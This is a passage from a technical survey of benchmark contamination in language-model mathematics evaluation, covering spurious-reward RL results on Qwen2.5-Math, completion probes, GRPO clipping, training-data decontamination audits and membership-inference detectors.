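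Random coin-flip rewards took Shao and colleagues' model from 49.4% to 70.8%, slightly below the untrained model's score without the template. Correct rewards took it to 78.5%, about 6 points above that score. The two teams' setups differ, so the comparison is only approximate. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's team, reports a similar effect without any training. A prompt of meaningless filler text raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default.

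Wu and colleagues interpret the return to the no-template score as a sign of recall, but the model could also have learned to cope with the template, which lowers accuracy even on problems newer than the model. In their measurements, removing the template raised average accuracy over 16 samples per problem from 48.8% to 68.5% on MATH-500, from 3.5% to 6.9% on AIME 2025, and from 5.8% to 9.5% on a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench. The proportional gains were larger on the two newer benchmarks. Training that teaches the model to cope with the template should therefore raise scores on clean problems too. Contamination could still explain why the no-template score on MATH-500 is as high as 72.2%.

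### Completing a problem from its first 60%

Wu and colleagues checked whether Qwen2.5 had seen the test by cutting each problem off partway and letting the model continue. One MATH-500 problem asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Given only the text up to "n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and then solved it correctly. Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question, one about divisors.

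The table gives the percentage of problems whose missing text the model reproduced exactly, when it saw the first 80% or the first 60%.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 80% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 60% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 17.8 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 55.4 | 42.2 | 4.8 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
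| MinervaMath | 2.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

AMC is another American contest, and MinervaMath is a set of university-level problems. A model can sometimes complete a problem it has not seen, because some endings are easy to guess. Contest problems often close with a stock request, such as asking for m + n after defining a fraction m/n. The Qwen team released Qwen2.5 in 2024, before the AIME 2025 contest, yet the model completed 5 of the 30 problems when given the first 80% of each. Llama completed 3. When given the first 60%, neither model completed any.

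As a baseline from outside mathematics, Tu and colleagues ran the same probe on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Given the first 80% of each question, a Llama 3 model reproduced the ending exactly in 19.9% of cases, Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 12.5% and Qwen2.5-32B in 23.1%. The last fifth of a short question is only a few words, and the start often determines them. SimpleQA is public, so training exposure could explain some of these completions, but the Qwen models show no consistent advantage over Llama.

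When a model is shown the first 80% of a problem, a completion rate of up to about 20% is weak evidence of a leak. Llama's 17.8% on MATH-500 is within that range. Qwen's 54.6% is far above it, even though Qwen was shown only 60% of each problem, and guessing from that much text almost never worked on the newer sets.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the model's continuation contained the correct answer, since completing a question shows only that the model saw the question. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct answer 53.6% of the time on MATH-500 and 2% of the time on LiveMathBench. On AIME 2024, it correctly answered 4 of the 30 problems whether it saw the full text or only the first 40%.

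The paper's comparison with Llama on this measure is less informative, because Llama3.1-8B solved very few MATH-500 problems even when they were complete. In the same setup, it solved 1.6% of the complete problems and 2.4% of the shortened ones. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is a fairer comparison, since it solved 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones. Qwen's lead over that model is smaller but still large.

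Even these answers may not all come from memory, because a model can reconstruct a question and then work it out. Qwen reconstructed 54.6% of the problems exactly. If it solved those at its usual rate of 72.2%, it would answer about 39% of all the problems correctly, but it answered 53.6%. The difference could come from remembered answers, from near-exact reconstructions that leave the answer unchanged, or from a tendency for the most widely copied problems to be easy. Many of the solutions contained Python code, which suggests that the coding habit and the leak overlap. For some problems, the model may begin to reproduce a stored solution by starting to write code.

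Tu and colleagues found the same pattern in their replication. Given 80% of a MATH-500 problem, three Qwen models answered correctly 58% to 60% of the time, while the Llama model did so 2.8% of the time. On AIME 2025, no model exceeded 3.3%. They call the probe precise but incomplete, because it can miss problems that the model saw with different wording.

Later training can also keep the probe from detecting exposure. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Qwen3-14B, the finished chat model, completed 7.4%. A low rate in a chat model is therefore poor evidence that its pretraining data was uncontaminated.

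### Random arithmetic with no answers to remember

Wu and colleagues next needed problems that nobody could have posted online. They wrote a program that combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions of 1 to 20 arithmetic steps. The benchmark, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems at each length. They trained models on 700 problems of one length, either five or ten steps, and tested them on the other 300.

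The answers are often long decimals, such as 8586.00036544592, so an exact match would almost never earn a reward. The correct reward gave partial credit instead:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the true answer and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is the decimal above, an answer of 8586 receives a reward of almost 1, 8587 receives about 0.50 and 9000 receives about 0.48.

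With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed the base model's best reward in 16 samples. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Inverted rewards, which favored wrong answers, quickly ruined performance. On five-step problems, some runs with spurious rewards improved slightly, which the team attributes to learning the answer format. On ten-step problems, this gain mostly disappeared. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct never passed its own best reward in 16 samples, even when trained with correct rewards.

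Wu and colleagues, in a paper in the 2026 AAAI proceedings, conclude that contamination explains the MATH-500 result. They reason that if mathematical strength alone let Qwen improve from random rewards, its scores on RandomCalculation should have improved too.

RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than exposure. Its problems state the whole calculation, whereas MATH-500 problems leave the model to find a method. The model therefore has little room to switch to a better habit, so Shao and colleagues' explanation also predicts little gain from random rewards here. The rewards differ too, because the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers while random rewards stayed at 0 or 1. The reported score is the average reward, so it rises when wrong answers get closer. The experiment does show that this model can learn something from correct rewards that it cannot learn from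 random ones, but it is at most suggestive evidence about what caused the MATH-500 gain. Surpassing the best of 16 samples is also only a modest sign of new ability, since the sharpening dispute concerns results over hundreds of samples.

The team also compared the wording of responses before and after training, using an overlap score that runs from 0 to 1. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on ten-step arithmetic. They take the higher figure as a sign that the model was recalling memorized text. But two solutions to an ordinary word problem probably share more wording than two long chains of decimals, whether or not the model has memorized any of them.

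### How clipping could turn noise into a push

Random rewards should push a token's probability up as often as down, but both teams point out that clipping in GRPO can upset this balance. To keep updates small, GRPO sets limits around each token's old probability, usually at 0.8 and 1.2 times its value. Once the token's probability rises above the upper limit, penalties can still lower it but rewards have no effect, and below the lower limit only rewards have an effect. Under random rewards, clipping therefore pulls a token that has passed either limit back towards its old probability.

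Wu and colleagues compare two tokens, with old probabilities of 0.85 and 0.5. The first has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the downward pull never starts. The upward pull still applies below 0.68, so the net effect of the noise is to raise the token's probability. The second token has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, which small updates rarely cross, so the random pushes roughly cancel.

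The upward bias applies to any token with a probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. In a sample of 100 MATH-500 problems, the numbers in Qwen's answers mostly had high probabilities. In ten-step RandomCalculation problems, the probabilities were more spread out, and 0.5 was typical.

The argument explains how random rewards could strengthen whatever the model already does with confidence. It doesn't settle whether that behavior is reciting a remembered number or starting with a line of Python. Shao and colleagues derive the same bias and use it to explain why the model's use of code grew. When they turned clipping off, random rewards gave no reliable gain over 650 steps, although some runs improved by chance. Their February 2026 revision puts clipping first and presents code as a case study.

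Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. They repeated the random-reward training with Shao's settings and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved, and runs with it sometimes declined. They also calculate that the unclipped signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison is weaker evidence because it ignores direction. Random updates cancel over many steps, while a small bias in a constant direction adds up. The training runs are better evidence against the clipping explanation, though both teams found that results without clipping vary widely from run to run.

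Other researchers had suggested that models score better simply because training lowers entropy, making their outputs more predictable. Chen and colleagues found that entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and that accuracy could improve in either case. Lower entropy helps only if the answers that become more common are right. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME contests, accuracy fluctuated without a meaningful gain.

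Their own explanation is that random rewards harm stronger models less. If c of G sampled answers are right, random labels reduce the total reward of the right answers, measured relative to the group mean, by an average of c(G − c)/G. With 16 samples, the reduction is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are. This may explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve. The right answers' total reward from a perfect verifier would also be exactly c(G − c)/G, so random rewards, on average, entirely cancel the push towards right answers.

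Chen and colleagues also argue that the effect goes beyond contamination. Random rewards helped the reasoning model QwQ-32B and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In one run without clipping, the distilled Llama rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training broke down around step 150. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not show similar gains, although Shao and colleagues did see slower improvement.

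These results are decent evidence that contamination alone is not enough to produce the effect, but weaker evidence that the effect can occur without contamination. QwQ also comes from the Qwen team, and Chen and colleagues describe the distilled Llama's base model and teacher as contaminated on MATH-500. Their runs with that model also capped responses at 8,192 tokens, so learning to finish sooner could have raised its score. Oertell and colleagues (2025), whom Chen and colleagues cite, found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning, and they attribute the reported gains to algorithmic heuristics and evaluation artefacts.

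### Searching for recall inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, from January 2026, compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on spurious rewards. One measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. As training on wrong labels progressed, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, but the perplexity of the question and answer together rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. The paper interprets this as a shortcut from the question to a stored answer, formed at the expense of the model's general command of language.

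To locate the shortcut, the researchers copied internal activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the improvement carried over. This and other probes suggested that retrieval starts in layers 18 to 20 and that layers 21 and 22 adapt the signal for the rest of the network.

They then restored the original weights in parts of the trained model. On MATH-500 questions the study counts as leaked, resetting layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy from 98% to 86%, and resetting layers 21 and 22 cut it by 6 points. Accuracy on questions not counted as leaked barely changed.

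The researchers also built a detector that flags suspicious prompts and dampens 50 neurons in layer 19 only for those prompts. It flagged 79 of 128 leaked questions, and dampening the neurons removed 19 correct answers. It flagged no problems from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

The study's weak point is how it picks leaked questions. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That includes questions where the model learned the answer format or was luckier the second time. In the reset test, the base model already answered 78% of the MATH-500 group correctly, even though the group was supposed to contain only questions it got wrong. Training had added 20 points, and the reset removed 12 of them. When answers on LiveMathBench change from wrong to right, the study attributes this to formatting and existing ability.

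The MinervaMath results add to the doubt. The study treats MinervaMath as contaminated, and resetting layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on its leaked questions from 88% to 72%. Yet Wu and colleagues' probe found almost no sign that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen MinervaMath. The probe may have missed a leak, or these layers may do something more general than retrieve leaked answers. LiveMathBench is the clean control, and accuracy on its wrong-to-right questions stayed at 70% after every reset. But the trained model solves only 21 of the 100 LiveMathBench problems, so the control includes few questions. Choosing the leaked questions with the partial-prompt probe before training would have avoided the circularity.

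### Problems from 2025

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was almost certainly trained on much of MATH-500, but this doesn't show that random rewards raised its score by drawing out memorized material. A good test would vary exposure while keeping the task and the reward the same. Comparing results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests comes close to this. The 2024 problems could have been in Qwen2.5's training data, and the partial-prompt probe suggests that they were, while the 2025 problems were published too late to be included.

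In Shao and colleagues' experiments, wrong labels and random rewards each raised the AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, the gains from rewards other than the answer key ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. The difference fits contamination, and the two contests are a closer comparison than RandomCalculation provides. Still, each contest has only 30 problems, so a gain of 4.5 points is little more than one problem. Tu and colleagues report that the random seed and decoding settings alone can move AIME scores by 3 to 5 points. The 2025 problems were also harder for the base model, which solved 6.9% of them without the template, compared with 18.3% of the 2024 problems. The small gains on AIME 2025 are about what one would expect from overcoming the template.

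Other training without an answer key has helped on new problems. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) rewarded responses for a valid format and a moderate length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score across AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023 rose from 36.6% to 56.8%, compared with 53.0% for training on correct answers. With clipping disabled, the average still reached 55.0%. Format learning dominated the first 15 steps, which accounted for about 85% of the improvement.

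The method worked on other model families too. Mistral's mathematics model improved from 23.6% to 31.8%, close to the 32.9% it reached with correct answers. Xin and colleagues also report considerable gains on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, where the Qwen models are unlikely to have seen the answers.

A model can therefore improve on clean problems without help from an answer key, leaked data or clipping. But format and length carry some information about correctness, since a response that hits the length limit before finishing or never states an answer can't be marked correct. Xin and colleagues' result helps explain the part of Qwen's gain that came from better-presented answers, but not how training on random rewards would lead a model to present answers better.

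The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing RLVR methods on several model families and including spurious rewards as a control. In the original experiment, rewards based on the answer key raised the score by 29.1 points and coin-flip rewards raised it by 21.4, a difference of 7.7 points. Without the coin-flip result, a reader would have credited the verifier with the full 29.1 points, almost four times that difference.

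## Searching the training data and the model for leaked items

The dispute over Qwen2.5 has lasted partly because outsiders cannot read the text Alibaba trained it on. Auditors can search published training data for test items, and developers can search their own. If the data is closed, outside auditors have to infer from the model's outputs whether it contained those items.

### From matching words to judging meaning

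An audit of training data usually starts with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. To check a test item with 8-grams, the auditor lists every run of eight words in it and looks for the same runs in the training text. A 40-word item has 33 such runs. Only exact matches count, so changing every eighth word leaves no run intact, even though 35 of the 40 words are the same.

Requiring a longer matching run reduces accidental matches but misses more copies with small edits. Developers use different lengths. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine model releases and found lengths from 10 (DeepSeek-R1) to 20 (Claude Opus 4.5). Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned checking for similar meaning, and it gave no details.

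Substring matching compares characters instead of words. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched the training data for 50-character stretches of test items. The method suits formulas and code, which don't divide neatly into words, but one changed character can break a match.

Embedding search looks for training texts that are similar in meaning to a test item. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how similar two directions are, and is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones. The search returns the training texts whose vectors are closest to the test item's, which can include paraphrases and translations but also texts that only share its topic.

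In the last step, therefore, a person or a language model reads each candidate next to the test item and judges whether it reveals the item. This judge sees only the candidates that the earlier steps found. Some developers skip this step and let the embedding model and a chosen threshold determine which examples stay. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), an audit of how models depend on one another, reports that NVIDIA removed Nemotron training examples whose vectors were too close to problems from HumanEval, MBPP and two other programming benchmarks.

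### An audit of nine million training examples

Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of current practice because it gives the counts for each step. Chang, Cheng and colleagues post-trained an open base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, beginning with supervised fine-tuning on 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets.

The team first took about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each item in ten benchmarks and searched for them in every training conversation. If a conversation contained at least half the phrases from any one item, the team dropped it. This removed 3,529 examples, of which 3,321 matched Terminal-Bench 2.0 and came from a single synthetic dataset. Another 11,874 examples matched SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The team traced those matches to routine testing code in one task and kept the examples.

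The team searched more thoroughly for leaked items from contest mathematics and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because these benchmarks leak most often. They checked every eight-word phrase instead of a sample, then ran an embedding search and read every close match. The phrase search found 26 leaked pairs, 25 of them from AIME 2024. Reading the close matches from the embedding search turned up 42 more.

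Even a complete 8-gram search missed 42 of the 68 confirmed pairs (62%), although most of the 68 were verbatim or lightly reformatted AIME 2024 problems, which should be the easiest kind to catch. The team also removed borderline cases, bringing the total removed to 4,187 examples, less than 0.05% of the data.

Chang and colleagues consider large-scale contamination very unlikely, but concede that such filters cannot rule out all leakage. They ran the same checks on the questions for each later stage of reinforcement learning. The audit does not cover GLM-4.5-Air-Base's pretraining text, so a generator could still have memorised AIME problems before Amazon's training began.

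### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They embedded a 1% sample of its pretraining text and all of its post-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each benchmark item, they took up to 100 close matches from each of five datasets and asked a Gemini model whether each was a duplicate. They then used a stronger Gemini model to check the pairs the first had marked as duplicates.

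Researchers found at least one semantic duplicate in Olmo's training data for 75.9% of the test problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, and for every problem in MBPP. The Olmo team had already filtered that data using 13-gram matching.

Under the researchers' broad definition, a training example is a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even when the training problem is harder or tells a different story. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of a sample of MBPP pairs, the problems had different statements but the same algorithm. One MBPP task asks for the volume of a sphere, and its match was a one-line function in another programming language. That function gives the answer, but so do many textbooks, and many people would consider learning from it ordinary education.

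Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they read only the closest matches and because, in a hand-labelled sample, the judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem included the test problem as a special case. However, wrong acceptances could inflate the figures, since one is enough to mark a problem as duplicated. If the judge wrongly accepted 1.4% of candidates at random, 76% of problems would get at least one false match among 100 candidates. The hand-labelled sample had only 23 CodeForces pairs of each kind, too few to rule out an error rate that low.

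The second review makes that many errors less likely. The share of pairs accepted also rose from near zero at low similarity to between 60% and 85% above a similarity of 0.8, a pattern that random mistakes would not produce. For MBPP, the judge accepted about 40% of the sampled matches, far more than its errors could explain. So the MBPP result is reliable under the study's definition, but the CodeForces figure could be too high or too low.

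### How little the standard filters catch

The researchers then ran published filters on the pairs they had confirmed.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs caught | MBPP pairs caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram overlap | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full pipeline | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full pipeline | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

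These rates may understate how well the filters work on raw text, because the Olmo team's own filtering had probably removed some of the easy cases. But they are the relevant rates for judging what remains after filtering.

Suppose that half of a benchmark's 2,000 items have leaked, and that a filter catches 6.5% of the leaked items and never flags a clean one. It flags 65 of the 1,000 leaked items. The other 935 pass, along with all 1,000 clean ones, so an item that passed has a 935/1,935, or 48%, chance of having leaked. Before the audit, the chance was 50%. In general,

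P(leaked, given that the item passed) = π(1 − s) / (1 − πs)

where π is the share of items that leaked and s is the share of leaked items that the filter catches. To bring the chance from 50% down to 5%, the filter would have to catch about 95% of leaked items.

The example treats 6.5% as the share of items the filter catches, but the study measured the share of pairs, and one item can have many duplicates. If an item has ten duplicates and the filter has an independent 6.5% chance of catching each, it will catch at least one 49% of the time. An auditor who discards every test item with a match would then remove more of the leaked items than in the example, but a developer who only deletes the matching training text would leave about nine of the ten duplicates in place.

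### Test puzzles in the reinforcement-learning data

Spiesberger and colleagues also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles on which the Olmo team reported scores. The team has since fixed the error. Any n-gram filter can find exact copies, so presumably nobody had checked the dataset against ZebraLogic.

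Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and the researchers think that training on the test puzzles probably caused the increase. That is plausible, but something else may have contributed, since the score had also risen by 10.4 points in the previous training stage, where the search found no duplicates. If the leak caused the whole increase and helped only with the copied puzzles, accuracy on those puzzles must have risen by about 9 points while accuracy on the rest stayed flat. Comparing accuracy on the two groups before and after reinforcement learning would test this.

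*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* records another check by the Olmo team, one that does not involve searching text. This "spurious-reward decontamination check" for Olmo 3's RL-Zero models covers ZebraLogic, GSM8K, two AIME contests and several other benchmarks. It uses the same control as the Qwen2.5 experiments. A score that rises under spurious rewards is suspect, but the rise alone does not prove a leak, and a flat score does not prove that the data is clean.

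A benchmark can also influence training without appearing in the training text. The same audit notes that a Nemotron configuration used LiveCodeBench problems for validation during reinforcement learning, while NVIDIA also reported LiveCodeBench-style scores as results. Developers use validation scores to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Each of these choices passes a little information from the test to the model, which a search of the training data won't find.

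### Gains on items with no duplicate

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of only one half. The third benchmark, MuSR, consists here of murder mysteries with two suspects. The model learned from reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the score before fine-tuning in brackets.

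| Benchmark | Training material | Copied half | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (66.0) | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| MuSR (66.0) | New stories with the same logic | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| MBPP (46.4) | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| MBPP (46.4) | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| ZebraLogic (36.9) | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| ZebraLogic (36.9) | Reworded copies | 39.2 | 36.2 |

The model improved as much on MuSR mysteries it had never seen as on those it had. The researchers call this shallow generalization, meaning that the improvement extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related mystery benchmark before and after training, which is only weak evidence that the improvement doesn't extend to related benchmarks. After training on MBPP duplicates, its score on the related HumanEval did rise, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks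 like ordinary learning.

They also tested a duplication rate closer to real conditions. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item, and applied that rate to MuSR. Of the 10,000 training examples, 500 were semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes, Olmo 3 scored 62.4% on the other 125 mysteries, compared with 51.0% after the same training without duplicates. Two Qwen models gained 9.9 and 11.4 points.

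The amount of contamination per item is realistic, but one example in twenty was a MuSR mystery, and the search had found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's real data. All three base models started at about 50%, as expected from guessing between two suspects. Part of Olmo 3's advantage came from the clean run, which reached 57.4% after five passes and then declined.

No answers had leaked for the other 125 mysteries, so the model cannot have recalled them. More likely it learned how these mysteries work from a stronger model's reasoning. With a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy after training on exact copies was 82.5% instead of 87.1%. Training on the most similar non-duplicates from Olmo 3's data barely helped, and Spiesberger and colleagues argue from this that duplication matters. But even the closest of those texts had a similarity of only about 0.4 to any MuSR item. A fairer control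 would be to train on new mysteries from the same generator, excluding any duplicates of test items.

The result raises another problem for claims about verifiers, separate from recall. A developer could remove every leaked item from a benchmark and still see a gain that came from duplicates of the removed items.

### Why the planted MATH copies did not transfer

These results seem to conflict with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, whose models memorised planted MATH solutions but failed on reworded versions of the problems. Several differences between the two studies could explain this.

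One difference is the models' starting ability. Schaeffer and colleagues' small models had almost no mathematical skill to build on. Olmo 3 has 7 billion parameters and had finished its ordinary training, so it could connect a new example to methods it already knew.

The training material also differed. The small models were trained repeatedly on the same wording, which rewards learning that wording. In Spiesberger and colleagues' study, some models were trained on several versions of an item along with explicit reasoning. The MBPP results suggest that this difference matters, because exact copies helped mainly with the copied half, while varied versions helped both halves about equally. The ZebraLogic results conflict with this, since exact copies helped with the unseen half and reworded ones did not. But much of that unseen half was already in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, so the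 comparison is hard to interpret.

The stage of training may also matter. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their contaminated models on MATH's training questions, the correct solutions to altered problems became more probable in 14 of 17 conditions. These small models could learn something transferable from fine-tuning, but not enough to raise their scores.

Finally, MuSR is narrower than MATH. One program generated all of MuSR's mysteries, and each has two possible answers, while MATH covers many topics and requires an exact result. No experiment has tested these differences one at a time. For large models, it is safer to assume that rewording a leaked problem does not make it harmless.

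### Inferring exposure from the model

If the training data is closed, auditors can use membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular item. The partial-prompt probe used on Qwen2.5 is a simple version. Most detectors use probabilities instead. The Loss detector flags text to which the model assigns a high average probability. Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, since a memorised text should contain few tokens with very low probability. LiRA compares the model with a reference model, to allow for text that any model could predict easily.

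Researchers measure detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen leaked item above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%, and a detector that ranks every leaked item above every clean one gets 100%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested whether reinforcement learning interferes with detecting contamination. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mixture that included half the questions from six benchmarks, with solutions from a stronger reasoning model. Then they ran GRPO for up to 64 steps, either on clean questions alone or on a mixture that again included the leaked ones. An outside auditor would not have the solutions used in training, so the detectors scored eight of the model's own answers to each question.

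| Detector | AUROC before GRPO | After GRPO on clean questions | After GRPO with leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 89.1% | 80.1% | 74.9% |
| Loss | 75.5% | 61.3% | 58.8% |
| Average of Loss, Min-K% and Max-K% | 73.4% | 58.3% | 55.8% |

In a longer run of 156 steps, the three detectors that use no reference model fell to nearly 50%. LiRA holds up better, but it assumes that the auditor has data resembling the developer's training data.

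A leak during fine-tuning can still inflate benchmark scores after reinforcement learning has removed most of its statistical trace. Before GRPO, the contaminated model averaged 47.2% on the six benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for a model fine-tuned only on clean data. After GRPO on clean questions, the contaminated model scored 45.6%. Wang and colleagues compare this with the 38.4% and report a remaining inflation of about 7 points. The fairer comparison is with the clean model after the same GRPO training, which scored 40.5%, leaving an inflation of about 5 points.

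### Clipping as the cause

Wang and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, the limit on GRPO's updates that also features in the dispute over random rewards. GRPO lowered the Loss detector's AUROC by 14.2 points with clipping and 2.2 points without it. They repeated the test with RAFT, a simpler method that trains a model on its own correct answers. Plain RAFT, which has no clipping, left detection intact, at 77.5%. A version with clipping lowered it to 57.6%, and removing the clipping from that version brought it back to 74.4%.

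In their explanation, the model's correct answers to leaked questions resemble one another and have high probability, while its correct answers to clean questions vary more and are sometimes unusual. Clipping weakens the influence of the unusual answers, so the update depends mainly on the typical ones. Training then raises the probability of the model's answers to clean questions faster than that of its answers to leaked questions, which closes the gap that detectors rely on.

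The derivation assumes that reinforcement learning uses the benchmark questions, both leaked and clean. In the experiments, the traces also faded when GRPO used other questions, which the derivation does not strictly cover. The runs with and without clipping are better evidence than the derivation. Ordinary forgetting probably did not cause the fading, because four more passes of fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the leak.

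A leak can escape detection even without a later round of GRPO. Wang and colleagues took finished reasoning models and, as the last training step, fine-tuned them on benchmark questions with worked solutions. The score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet most detectors did little better than chance. The models had also become more confident on unseen questions from the same benchmarks. This fits the MuSR result. When training on some items helps with the others, it is hard to detect a leak by comparing leaked items with clean ones.

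### What Self-Critique recovers

Tao and colleagues (ICLR 2026) propose Self-Critique, a method for detecting questions that were used in a model's reinforcement learning. It tests whether the model can switch away from a solution path that earned rewards in training.

The model first answers the question with greedy decoding. The auditor then shows it that answer and asks for a different solution. For both answers, the auditor records the entropy at each token, which is high when the model is unsure what comes next. This gives two sequences, E₁ and E₂, and the score is

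score = cosine similarity of E₁ and E₂ × (shorter length / longer length)

with zeros added to the end of the shorter sequence. A high score means that the pattern of certainty barely changed despite the request for a new approach, which suggests that the model trained on the question. If one answer is twice as long as the other, the score can be at most 0.5.

Self-Critique reached an average AUROC of 70% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 64% on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, across two AIME contests and two sets of logic puzzles. The best older detectors reached 59% and 54%. Even at 70%, the method ranks a clean question above a leaked one three times in ten. The AIME results are also imprecise because each contest supplied 15 leaked and 15 clean problems, which gives an AUROC of 72% a standard error of about 9 points.

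Self-Critique might detect the kind of concealed leak that Wang and colleagues found, but Tao and colleagues did not test it on that kind. Wang and colleagues' model saw the answers during fine-tuning and then went through GRPO, while Tao and colleagues looked for questions used in the reinforcement-learning stage.

Self-Critique is also less reliable when the model was exposed to the benchmark earlier. Tao and colleagues added half of the GSM8K test set to the reinforcement-learning data of a small Qwen model, whose pretraining data probably already included GSM8K. The method worked better when they kept only the questions with weaker signs of earlier exposure. It is therefore least reliable on old public benchmarks, which auditors most need to check.

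The score works without full access to the model. On AIME 2025, using only the three most probable alternatives for each token gave nearly the same result as using the top 50, so an auditor could use a commercial service that reports a few probabilities per token. But to decide what counts as a high score, the auditor needs clean items of the same kind for comparison, and there are none if every item in a public test may have leaked.

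### Auditing the verifier

A verifier with its own training data needs a separate audit. *Skywork-Reward* trained reward models on about 80,000 pairs of better and worse responses, then tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The maintainers of RewardBench told the developers that about 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with the test. A script that searched for shared runs of 7 to 13 words found 5,402 contaminated training prompts, which matched 673 prompts in RewardBench. The maintainers suspect that the Llama model that wrote the training prompts had been trained on the test prompts.

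The developers removed the matching pairs from the affected subset and retrained the models. The average score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger one. If the leaked pairs had inflated the original scores, removing them should have lowered the scores.

RewardBench tests which of two responses a model prefers, and an overlapping prompt does not reveal which response is better. The developers suggest that the removed pairs may even have taught preferences that conflict with the test. Differences of half a point could also come from variation between training runs. The case shows that a large overlap does not always produce a large gain, so an audit should include retraining on clean data where the budget allows.

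PRM800K deliberately includes problems from the test set of MATH, which originally had 7,500 training and 5,000 test problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected the dataset at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, to train a verifier that judges each step of a solution. It has about 800,000 labels on solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. The team worried about overfitting to the training problems, so it moved 4,500 of the test problems into the verifier's training data. The remaining 500, chosen at random, became MATH-500.

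Training a verifier on PRM800K therefore exposes it to 90% of the problems in the full MATH test set. If it is then evaluated on that set, its success at choosing among answers could come from having memorized which steps people marked as correct. MATH-500 avoids this problem for the verifier but not for the generator, as the Qwen2.5 results show.

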